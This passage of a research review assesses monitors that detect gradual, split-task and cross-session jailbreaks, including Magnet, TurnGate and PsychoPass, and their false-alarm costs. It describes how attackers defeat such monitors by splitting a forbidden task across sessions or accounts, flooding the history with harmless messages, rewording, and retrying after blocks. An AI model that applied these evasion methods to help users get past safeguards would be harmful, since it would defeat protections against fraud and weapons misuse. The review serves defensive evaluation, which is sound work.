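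Session resets can even help attackers. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on two forbidden tasks, one involving fraud and one a weapon. They divided each task into steps and delivered the same steps in three ways. An attack counted as successful if the results met at least half the items on a checklist for the finished product. On average, 18.7% of attacks succeeded when all the steps were in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Refusals also became less common among the failed attacks, which suggests the models were less able to recognize the forbidden task from its steps.

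Splitting the task made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the averages point to a trade-off. Clearing the history should help the assistant in the refund case, where earlier concessions lead to further ones. But when an attacker assembles separate answers, clearing the history also removes what could reveal the plan.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) compared split tasks with Crescendo, which works within one conversation. They used 50 difficult biology questions that models with strong safety training usually refuse. In the split attack, a weak model without safeguards wrote innocent-looking sub-questions, asked a stronger model each one separately, and worked out the final answer from the replies. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

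| Stronger model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Split into separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most with the models that refused most often. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but guessing can't explain all of GPT-5's gap between 13.0% and 50.6%.

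### Monitors that link sessions

A monitor has to keep some record of earlier sessions to catch these attacks. The simplest version reads the last several dozen messages from each account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless messages between the suspicious ones to push them out of that range. They therefore kept up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from each account, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single messages to 0.86. Large numbers of harmless messages still drove up false alarms.

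Azarafrooz tested a similar idea on 26 simulated attacks, each spread over 22 to 40 sessions. A second model then rewrote the sessions to look like authorized work.

| What the monitor reads | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| All sessions together | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

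A monitor that read the full logs did no better than one that read each session separately, although the logs filled less than 15% of the model's context window. This looks like the dilution that Albrethsen and colleagues reported within single conversations. The monitor that read only the selected messages did better, but it also flagged 3 of 14 harmless cases designed to look suspicious. Azarafrooz acknowledges that, with so few attacks, the differences could be due to chance.

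Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman propose, stores a record of attack components instead of messages. Experts first list the components that an attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which components they supplied, and the monitor combines the marks from all sessions. Suppose an attack has five components and four sessions supply 10000, 00100, 10000 and 00010, where 1 means that the component is present. The third session doesn't change the combined record because it only repeats the first component. After the fourth session, the record is 10110, or three of five components, which triggers the alarm if the threshold is 60%.

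In a test with 336 scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept a buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and a third, Magnet, caught 75.0%. About 95% of each monitor's alarms were correct. If half of the scenarios were attacks, as the percentages suggest, Magnet caught only five more than the buffer. When Isak and Dressman flooded the history with 25 copies of one session, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%.

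Because Magnet never deletes a mark, an honest customer's record can only move closer to the threshold. A web developer might collect several components of a fraud scheme over a year of ordinary work. Magnet also covers only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and only users who use a single account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last problem by linking different accounts. The monitor rates how suspicious each request is, converts the request into a list of numbers and groups it with similar requests from other users. If the request looks suspicious or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads it alongside the group's most suspicious earlier requests and decides whether to refuse the new request. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

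They hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic. With 100 times as much harmless traffic as attack traffic, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With only 10 times as much harmless traffic, their monitor caught more than 80% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2% to 3%. A real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack, so their monitor's advantage could be smaller there. Testers who knew how the monitor worked found that new file names or different vocabulary could scatter an attack over several groups and delay its detection. The team then changed the monitor to check related groups together.

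### The privacy cost of linking

To link sessions, a monitor has to keep information that a reset would otherwise discard. Someone who starts a new chat after discussing an illness or a debt may reasonably expect the service to forget that discussion, but a monitor that saves the most suspicious messages could keep parts of it. Magnet stores less text, but it records that a particular person has collected, say, three of the five components of an attack. An operator would have to decide how long to keep such a record, who may see it and how a customer can dispute it.

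Linking accounts intrudes further on privacy. The monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues compares every request with other users' requests, so a language model may read an honest user's conversation because it resembles someone else's attack. Isak and Dressman suggest checking payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses to find people who switch accounts. These checks would tie chats more firmly to a person. Researchers quoted by Stanford HAI say that even filters that only flag harmful use could face privacy objections.

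These drawbacks are easier to justify for a service that could help someone build a weapon than for a shop worried about refunds. The shop already stores the delivery date with the order. Software that checks this date before paying out would stop the coffee-grinder refund in any session and from any account, without storing any chats.

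## Can drift be seen before the assistant gives way?

A date check can act at the moment of the refund, so it needs no advance warning, but few harms are that easy to check. If someone is working step by step toward a weapon, the operator needs to notice while the assistant is still following its rules. In PsychoPass, published in June 2026, Ozmen and Majumdar looked for early signs in the shape of a conversation rather than in what anyone says.

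### A conversation as a path

PsychoPass converts each message into a list of up to 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and treats the list as a point in space. Messages with similar content lie close together, and a conversation traces a path through the points. Path length, L, is the sum of the distances between successive messages. Displacement, D, is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last. Directness is D/L.

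If two numbers represented each message instead of thousands, three messages might lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4). The steps are 3 and 4, so the path length is 7. The displacement is 5, so the directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. If the third message were at (0, 0) like the first, the directness would be zero.

Other features track a single number through the conversation. One is the longest run of messages in which that number never rises. Ozmen and Majumdar interpret such a run as the assistant gradually conceding. But this feature was most useful with an encoding in which each number represents one word and stays at zero while that word is absent. A series of zeros also counts as a run that never rises, so the interpretation is doubtful.

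A language model generated the conversations by carrying out Crescendo attacks on four models, one of them a copy of itself. Each attack lasted at most eight turns and ended as soon as a judge model ruled that it had succeeded. After a refusal, the attacker could remove the exchange from the conversation and try again, up to twice. Of the 7,525 attacks, 69.6% succeeded, with rates ranging from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B.

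Two simple classifiers were then used to separate the successful attacks from the failed ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. For example, if three successful attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the successful attack scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. In the first experiment, the AUROC was 0.991.

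### Counting turns by another name

That score was almost entirely due to conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count from the classifiers' inputs made no difference, because longer conversations also have longer paths.

Ozmen and Majumdar estimate how much of the score came from length with a standard formula:

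AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where *d* is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a *d* of 3.35. With length held equal, the best AUROC was 0.700, which corresponds to 0.74. If length and shape are independent, their squared distances add up, so shape accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%.

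A live monitor couldn't use this information anyway. At turn 2, nobody knows whether the conversation will end at turn 3 or turn 8.

For a fairer test, the researchers kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, with a precision of about 0.3 and a recall of 0.66 to 0.69. Out of 1,000 such conversations, the best classifier would catch about 149 of the 219 successful attacks, but it would also flag about 313 (40%) of the 781 failed ones.

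The cut also removed most of the successful attacks. By these percentages, the first experiment had about 5,240 and the second about 640, because the rest had succeeded within five turns. The result therefore applies to the slowest eighth of successful attacks.

Some of the remaining signal may come from differences between the four models. If features of the path reflect a model's writing style, a classifier could partly identify which model is answering and predict the outcome from how often that model gives way.

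### What two turns reveal

The researchers then removed more turns from the end and retrained the classifiers each time. The table shows results for one of the classifiers with the better of the two encodings, and for Llama Guard 4, which screens for harmful content.

| Turns seen | AUROC, path features | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 | Recall, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 | 24.2% |
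| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 | 4.3% |

Only the rows with five turns or fewer are true forecasts, because some attacks succeeded at turn 6. The AUROC of 0.609 after two turns is modest, but at least four turns before any of these attacks succeeded. Each row is from a single run, and the AUROC in the six-turn test typically varied by about 0.02 between runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

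With the last two turns removed, Llama Guard's scores were no better than guessing at separating attacks that later succeeded from those that later failed. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because it had no training on this data and both groups consisted of attacks. After two turns, it flagged only about 4% of the attacks that later succeeded and 6% of those that later failed, so its result did not come from recognizing every attack with equal confidence, which would also give an AUROC of 0.5.

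Ozmen and Majumdar also offer a mathematical explanation of why a few turns are enough. For a feature whose averages in the two groups differ by Δ, with a spread of σ, they prove that the error rate is at most

exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)).

With their own estimate of 0.74 standard deviations, this guarantees only that the error rate is at most 93%, which is not useful because random guessing has an error rate of 50%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% would require a difference of about 4.3 standard deviations.

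The study's biggest limitation is that it includes no harmless users. The same software produced all 7,525 conversations while trying to get forbidden content. The classifiers learned which attacks would work, but there is no evidence here that they could tell an attacker from a customer. The researchers suggest that a monitor of this kind could flag jailbreaks in progress, but it would also have to give ordinary conversations low scores, and they didn't test any.

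### Length in other tests

The same problem can make a monitor for customer conversations look better than it is. In the DeepContext test by Albrethsen and colleagues, the attacks had a median of 7 turns and a maximum of 49, while the harmless conversations had a median of 4 and a maximum of 18.

If the harmless conversations in a test are shorter than the attacks, even a monitor that ignores length will look better than it should, because it has fewer turns in which to raise a false alarm. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each turn would flag about 3.9% of harmless four-turn conversations but 6.8% of harmless seven-turn ones.

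Detectors that keep the highest score from any part of a conversation have a similar bias, because a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score. This may partly explain why GradSafe was much better at telling attacks from the harmless chats written by Gemini than from the real chats. Most of the Gemini chats had only two turns, while Sheta and colleagues matched the real chats to the attacks in length. The real chats were also messier and more varied, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to length.

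Mishra and colleagues found a more extreme case in one of their monitors, which adds up three signals, including how far the conversation has moved from its starting point. Its AUROC was 0.9999 on CoSafe, where the number of turns alone reveals which conversations are attacks. When they compared the same gradual attacks, all with three user turns, with 132 ordinary chats that also had three, the AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning that an ordinary chat outscored an attack about 92% of the time. Ordinary users change the subject, while an attacker has a reason to stay close to it. PsychoPass relies on similar measurements of movement, so it could also score ordinary conversations higher than attacks once real customers are included.

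### What a fair test needs

The first requirement is to match conversation lengths. An easy check is to test how well the number of turns alone predicts the labels. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without matched lengths.

The attacks and harmless conversations should also match in topic. If every attack is about chemistry and every harmless conversation is about cooking, a monitor can tell them apart just by detecting chemistry. Mishra and colleagues paired each eight-turn attack with a harmless conversation of the same length on the same topic. On these pairs, their simple sum of signals had an AUROC of 0.60, and at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations.

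The trained GRU monitor did far better, with an AUROC of 0.993, but part of that came from recognizing stock phrases, because the conversations used a limited set of templates. When GPT-4o-mini reworded each template in eight ways, the AUROC dropped to 0.829. A version trained to ignore differences between kinds of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and the reworded templates.

Finally, a test needs hard negatives, meaning harmless conversations that resemble attacks, because most harmless conversations don't. For the shop, a good one would be a conversation in which a customer mentions a hospital stay, asks whether exceptions exist and accepts the answer. Lin and colleagues made theirs by rewriting the risky turns in attacks as discussions of how to stay safe. They also matched the overall distribution of lengths across 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless conversations. Rewritten conversations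 can still have a recognizable style, so a test should also include conversations with real customers.

### How much warning do monitors give?

Published measures of earliness count from different points, so the numbers in this table can't be ranked.

| Monitor | What the researchers measured | Result | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | Turns from the alarm to the compliance point | 1.06 to 1.20 | 6.6% to 8.0% |
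| RECAST | Turns from the alarm to the first unsafe turn, for the 88.3% of attacks it warned of in time | 2.41 | 12.3% |
| GRU monitor, first version | Turns left in an eight-turn conversation | 1.83 | 0.8% |
| GRU monitor, second version | Turns left in an eight-turn conversation | 3.65 | 29.2% |
| DeepContext | Turn of the alarm | 4.24 | About 3.5% |
| PsychoPass | AUROC after two turns | 0.61 | Not tested |

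(TurnGate aims to block at the closure turn, and its timing is a matter for the next section.)

RECAST, built by Lin and colleagues, is the only monitor in the table that forecasts when the assistant will fail. After each turn, it compares the latest exchange with recent ones and with older ones that have become relevant again. It then estimates the probability that the conversation will become unsafe in one turn, in two turns and so on, or not within the forecast period. For example, it might give 10% for the next turn, 35% for the one after, 25% for the third and 30% for later or never. Its forecasts of the first unsafe turn were off by 0.31 turns on average. That is surprisingly precise, and may mean that the attacks in the data follow a fairly regular schedule. A person who pauses or changes plans would probably be harder to predict.

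Mishra and colleagues define how early their GRU monitors warn in two ways. In their results, they count the turns left in the conversation after the warning, but in their description of the method, they count back from the turn where the attack pattern begins. The second version of the monitor warned almost two turns earlier than the first but flagged far more harmless conversations, which is the usual trade-off.

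We can't calculate how many turns of warning DeepContext gives by subtracting its figure from the median attack length of 7 turns, because the assistant may have given way well before the last turn. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report when it gave way.

The lead also depends on how long the attacks take. If the assistant complies at turn *c*, an alarm at turn 1 gives the largest possible lead, *c* − 1. The successful attacks in PsychoPass took 3.3 turns on average, so even a monitor that flagged every first message would have an average lead of only 2.3 turns. The successful Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues generated averaged 3.13 user turns, which limits the average lead to about 2.1. RECAST's lead of 2.41 turns would be impossible on either set.

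Together, these studies suggest that a monitor can often warn one or two turns before the assistant gives in, at least on generated attacks like those it was trained on. That gives software enough time to refuse, add a reminder or switch to a stricter check, but staff would rarely have time to read the conversation, because the next message may arrive within seconds. The averages also don't show which attacks set off the alarm too late. Of these researchers, only Lin and colleagues report what share of attacks their monitor warned of in time.

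### When the opening is identical

An attacker can begin with exactly the words an honest user would choose, and the assistant will give the same kinds of answers. A monitor that sees only the conversation then has the same input in both cases, so it has to give both the same score. Better training can't remove this limit on early warning.

This puts a ceiling on early detection. Suppose 30% of attackers give themselves away in the first two turns, and the other 70% open just as honest customers do. If a monitor flags 5% of honest customers by turn 2, it will also flag 5% of the attackers who are indistinguishable from them. At best, it catches

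0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5%

of attackers by that point. A larger model or more training data can't raise this figure. The monitor has to flag more honest customers, wait for more turns, or use information from outside the conversation, such as the account's history.

We don't know what share of attackers have openings indistinguishable from those of ordinary chats, but the results of Sheta and colleagues suggest it could be large. Their successful Crescendo attacks usually began with a factual, historical, fictional or policy question and narrowed from there. Llama Guard 3, which received the user's messages one at a time, had an AUROC of 0.14 on these attacks, meaning that it scored an ordinary chat as more suspicious than a successful attack about 86% of the time. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the ordinary chats, it caught none of the 149 attacks. Reversing the scores wouldn't solve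 the problem, because the monitor would then flag people for being polite and formal.

These scores cover all of the user's messages, including the late ones, but none of the assistant's replies. A monitor that also reads the replies has more evidence, but only once the assistant has started to make concessions.

The limit applies to judging a user's intent, which an operator who only wants the assistant to keep to its rules may not need to know. In the refund case, an honest customer and a manipulative one could send the same eight messages, and no monitor could tell them apart. But in both conversations, the assistant says at turn 5 that exceptions are possible, which contradicts the system prompt. A monitor that compares each reply with the shop's rules could raise an alarm there, three turns before the refund. It would have nothing to detect in the first four turns, because the customer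 has only asked questions and the assistant has kept to the rule.

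## Does detection hold against an attacker who keeps trying?

An alarm at turn 5 of the refund conversation stops one attempt, but a determined customer can learn from each refusal and rephrase the question, go back to an earlier point or start a new chat. Most tests of monitors leave this out because they use recorded conversations. They count an attack as caught once it is blocked, even though a real attacker might then try something else. Hu and colleagues, whose detector caught 92.1% of the attacks in their benchmark, list robustness to adaptive attackers as future work.

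### What recordings leave out

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by persisting. Language models played the attackers and had up to 15 rounds to make Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro break a rule, for example by revealing a password. In the first round, they succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and these rates were still rising at the end.

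Learning from earlier attempts helped the attacker, as did having more attempts. In a smaller test on three tasks, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. With the same number of attempts but without that history, it succeeded in none of 36.

Recorded attacks also work best against the model they were developed on. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model but in only 11.8% against the others. An operator who tests a new assistant on old recordings could therefore think it is well protected when the attacks were simply made for a different model.

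Other defenses have performed badly once attackers adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defenses reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% against defenses that had done well on fixed attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found adaptive attacks far more effective than static ones. None of these results is specific to monitors that read whole conversations, so the live test of TurnGate is especially useful.

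### How TurnGate learned when to block

TurnGate, released in May 2026, checks each drafted reply before the user sees it and aims to block at the closure turn.

Shen and colleagues started with 400 harmful goals and 400 harmless requests, half about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. Software generated 20 dialogues from each, giving 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. The harmless ones cover similar topics and use similar technical vocabulary to the harmful ones. All dialogues from the same goal went into the same part of the data, so TurnGate wasn't tested on a different version of an attack it had trained on. The test set is 15% of the data, about 1,200 dialogues of each kind, but these come from only 60 harmful goals and 60 harmless requests.

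Training started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had two stages. In the first, the model learned from labeled examples whether to pass or block at each turn. Most turns call for a pass, so if training weights every turn equally, the model can do well by rarely blocking. A version trained that way missed 73.8% of harmful dialogues. Giving more weight to turns with larger rewards or penalties cut the miss rate to 37.9%.

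The second stage, reinforcement learning, judges each decision partly by what happens later:

A_t = R_t + w × A_(t+1).

R_t is the reward for the decision at turn *t*, *w* determines how much later results count, and A_t is the resulting score, which training tries to raise. Suppose the closure turn is turn 3, a correct pass earns 1, a miss costs 5 and *w* is 0.9. If the monitor passes all three turns, the score is −5 at turn 3, 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 at turn 2, and 1 + 0.9 × (−3.5) = −2.15 at turn 1. The first two passes were correct, but training discourages them anyway because a miss followed. (Shen and colleagues also rescale the rewards, which this example leaves out.)

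This may be why the second stage made TurnGate more likely to block early. Misses fell by 20.2 percentage points, but early blocks accounted for 13.1 of those points and blocks at the exact turn for only 7.1.

### Results on recorded dialogues

The table compares TurnGate with some of the other monitors that Shen and colleagues tested.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
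|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate, first training stage only | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful dialogues, about half of them at exactly the right turn. It also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless ones.

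Given only the user's messages, and so no record of what the assistant had revealed, GPT-5.2 stopped 58.8% of the harmful dialogues but also 35.2% of the harmless ones. With the same method, the much smaller Qwen3-4B stopped only 10.2% of the harmless dialogues but missed 83.1% of the harmful ones.

Seeing the replies is not enough, however. Even with them, GPT-5.2 stopped 21.3% of harmful dialogues and 17.4% of harmless ones, so it could barely tell the two apart. It was told to judge whether the latest exchange produced harmful content, but an exchange can complete a dangerous set of answers without containing harmful content itself. TurnGate was trained on this problem. Shen and colleagues didn't train a version without the replies, so we can't tell how much of TurnGate's advantage comes from reading them.

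The two off-the-shelf guard models received the whole dialogue and the drafted reply but missed most attacks. Having another model summarize the dialogue first didn't help.

Labels for individual turns also mattered. A model trained only on whether the whole dialogue was harmful missed 8.9% of attacks, but it blocked 62.9% of them too early and interrupted 39.1% of the harmless dialogues.

### The live test

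In the live test, an automated attacker pursued the harmful goals from the test set against an assistant protected by TurnGate. The attacker chose each message based on the replies it had received. After a block or an unhelpful answer, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.

The attacker reached 26% of its goals with one round of five attempts, and just under 68% with five rounds (25 attempts). With five rounds, it reached about 77% against Intention Analysis, which asks a language model what the user is trying to achieve. Qwen3Guard did little better than no monitor.

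TurnGate did best, but its lead over the strongest rival was only about nine points after five rounds. The recorded test, in which TurnGate missed 17.7% of attacks, would have been a very poor guide to how it holds up against 25 attempts. Shen and colleagues don't report false alarms in the live test, so we can't tell whether the monitors were equally strict with honest users.

If every round had an independent 26% chance of success, five rounds would succeed

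1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 78%

of the time. The actual figure is lower, probably because some goals are harder than others and the easy ones fall first. After the first round, the remaining goals fell at an average rate of about 19% per round. If that rate continued, the attacker would reach about 89% of its goals after ten rounds. The rate could well keep falling, and some goals might never succeed, but a service that allows unlimited retries shouldn't assume that the success rate stops at 68%.

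The live attacker also used the same method that Shen and colleagues used to generate TurnGate's training data. It adapted to blocks, but nobody designed it specifically to exploit TurnGate's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues did design such attacks for the defenses they tested.

### New topics, assistants and attackers

Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one topic and tested it on recorded dialogues about the other.

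| Trained on | Tested on | Harmless passed | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 97.4% | 11.8% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 73.9% | 41.2% |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 92.9% | 20.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 86.3% | 50.3% |

On new topics, TurnGate's share of missed attacks more than doubled for cybersecurity and more than tripled for chemistry, though they call the loss moderate. TurnGate still had the best overall score on a new topic among the methods they compared.

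The monitors trained and tested on a single topic also did surprisingly well compared with the main version, which was trained on both. If each topic makes up half of the main test, using a separate monitor for each would pass about 95% of harmless dialogues and miss about 16% of harmful ones. The main version passed 83.4% and missed 17.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference needs confirming, but an operator that knows which subjects are risky for it might do better with a specialized monitor for each.

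Transfer was uneven in live tests as well. With five rounds of attempts, TurnGate lowered attack success in 10 of 12 categories from other collections of harmful requests. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on the *TurnGate* project page that the largest reductions were up to 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. TurnGate made no difference for economic harm or for one collection's malware and hacking requests. The malware and hacking result is worrying because half of TurnGate's training was on cybersecurity.

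TurnGate trained on conversations with GPT-5.2, but it also lowered attack success when it protected Gemini 3.1 Pro. It helped against a different automated attacker, though less than against the one it trained on.

### Why retries favor the attacker

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, analyze a harder case, in which the attacker splits a task into pieces and requests them through accounts that the service can't connect. Suppose the attacker needs several pieces, the best way of asking for piece *i* gets through with probability r_i, and each piece allows *R* independent attempts. The chance of collecting all the pieces is

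V = ∏ [1 − (1 − r_i)^R],

where ∏ means multiplying the results for all the pieces. With four pieces and a probability of 0.3 for each, the attacker succeeds only 0.8% of the time with one attempt per piece. With five attempts, the figure is 48%, and with ten it is 89%. As *R* grows, V approaches 100% unless the monitor always blocks at least one necessary piece. But under their assumptions, honest users who need that piece wouldn't get it either.

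A blocked attacker also learns that one way of asking failed and can try another. The service can't use the block to correct its own mistakes, because it doesn't learn whether it stopped an attack or an honest customer.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 programming tasks related to cyberattacks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. In one setup that favored the defense, a simple filter based on wording let through an average of 8.75% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt at each piece. One retry raised this to 98.75%. In a separate simulation, an attacker that learned only from whether each request passed had a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach.

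Monitoring a single conversation can still be useful despite these results. When all the pieces arrive in the same conversation, the monitor can see that they belong together, and that information is missing in this setting. Sun and colleagues didn't test TurnGate, but their work suggests that a better reading of each request can't make up for unlimited attempts from accounts that seem unrelated.

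### Making blocks count

TurnGate reads the latest message, the drafted reply, and only those earlier exchanges that reached the user. If an attacker returns to an earlier point after a block, the blocked exchange is no longer in the conversation, so the next attempt looks like the first. SpecGuard has a similar gap because it doesn't update its record when it withholds a draft. An operator can fix this by recording each block outside the conversation and giving that record to the monitor as evidence.

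In its recorded results, TurnGate blocked 82.3% of harmful dialogues and 16.6% of harmless ones, so a block multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by roughly five. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the probability that a particular user is one rises to about 0.5% after one blocked conversation, 2.4% after two and 11% after three. This assumes that the blocks are independent and that honest users' conversations resemble the difficult ones in the test. Blocks would not be independent for a chemist whose ordinary work keeps triggering the same mistake, and the calculation would quickly overestimate the chance that the chemist is an attacker.

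Three blocks are therefore a good reason to look more closely at a user, but not to close the account. The operator could use a stricter threshold for that user's next requests on the same subject, or have a person review the conversations. It could also let old blocks expire, so that a few mistakes spread over a year don't add up.

Limiting attempts can still help a lot. If all attempts are equally likely to succeed, a 26% success rate over five attempts means about 6% per attempt. An attacker limited to three attempts would then succeed about 17% of the time, compared with the 68% measured after 25. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that limiting attempts made stronger models considerably more robust but did little for weaker ones, which attackers can break quickly. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that needs so many queries, and triggers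 so many flags, that many services would ban the account before it succeeded.

There is also some direct evidence that remembering failed attempts helps the defense. When Jain and colleagues let the model under attack remember earlier rounds, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. The rate was only 14.8% for an attacker with instructions written for a model with memory. Each figure comes from only 54 trials, and the assistant had the memory, not a separate monitor. THRD's stricter policy of refusing everything after the first refusal also lowered attack success.

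Counting blocked attempts only works if the monitor blocks some of them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) built a running-score monitor with the CUSUM method and tested it on publicly available attacks that didn't adapt to it. It raised an alarm on only 12.1% of the successful attacks. They attribute this to attacks whose individual turns look harmless and so add little to the score.

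An attacker can also escape a per-account count by opening new accounts. Sun and colleagues suggest making this harder with payment requirements, rate limits or credentials that prove someone is a distinct person without revealing who they are. In two months of testing by people who knew how the system worked, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that their monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts.

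For refunds, the shop can count attempts more reliably by order number than by account, because every attempt to return the coffee grinder has to name the same order. The shop can store each refused request with the order number. If the customer starts a new chat or uses another account, the assistant can look up the order and find the earlier refusal and the reason for it.

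## What do false alarms cost in customer settings?

Most people who contact a shop again about a refused refund are not attackers. They may have found the receipt or thought of a better way to explain the problem. If the assistant grows more suspicious after every refusal, it will treat some of these honest customers badly. The number affected depends on the monitor's false-positive rate and on how rare attacks are, and the harm depends on what the operator does after an alarm.

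### When 3% of alarms are right

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its monitor has a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%, the figures that Hu and colleagues reported for their two-level detector. In one day the monitor catches

100 × 0.921 ≈ 92 attacks

and flags

99,900 × 0.028 ≈ 2,797 harmless conversations.

Only 92 of the 2,889 alarms are right, or about 3%. On Hu and colleagues' own benchmark, 95.9% of the same detector's alarms were right, because attacks made up 41.7% of the conversations. If *p* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

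precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 41.7% (the benchmark) | 95.9% | 0.04 |
| 2% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 304 |

A shop doesn't know its own *p*. Customers who try to talk their way into a refund are probably much more common than people who want help with a weapon, so a shop's *p* may be closer to the value in the second row than the one in the last.

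Better recall would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 100 attacks, only 3.5% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, also say that a detector's false-positive rate must be "exceptionally low" for it to be deployed. Theirs missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which in the example would mean about 100 correct alarms and 100 false ones. They kept it that accurate by retraining it every week on its own classifications. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. But the detector classified single messages, and the attacks dated from 2023 and were not designed to evade it.

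Small tests can't confirm rates this low. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,000 wrongly flagged customers a day in the example.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how common a problem is. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. But a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce the same figure even if nobody was ill.

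### How small risks add up over a conversation

The 2.8% applies to one verdict per conversation. If a monitor gives a verdict after every turn, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-turn conversation is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

| Turns in the conversation | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
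| 5 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22.2% |

Even Piet and colleagues' 0.1% would grow to about 2% over 20 messages.

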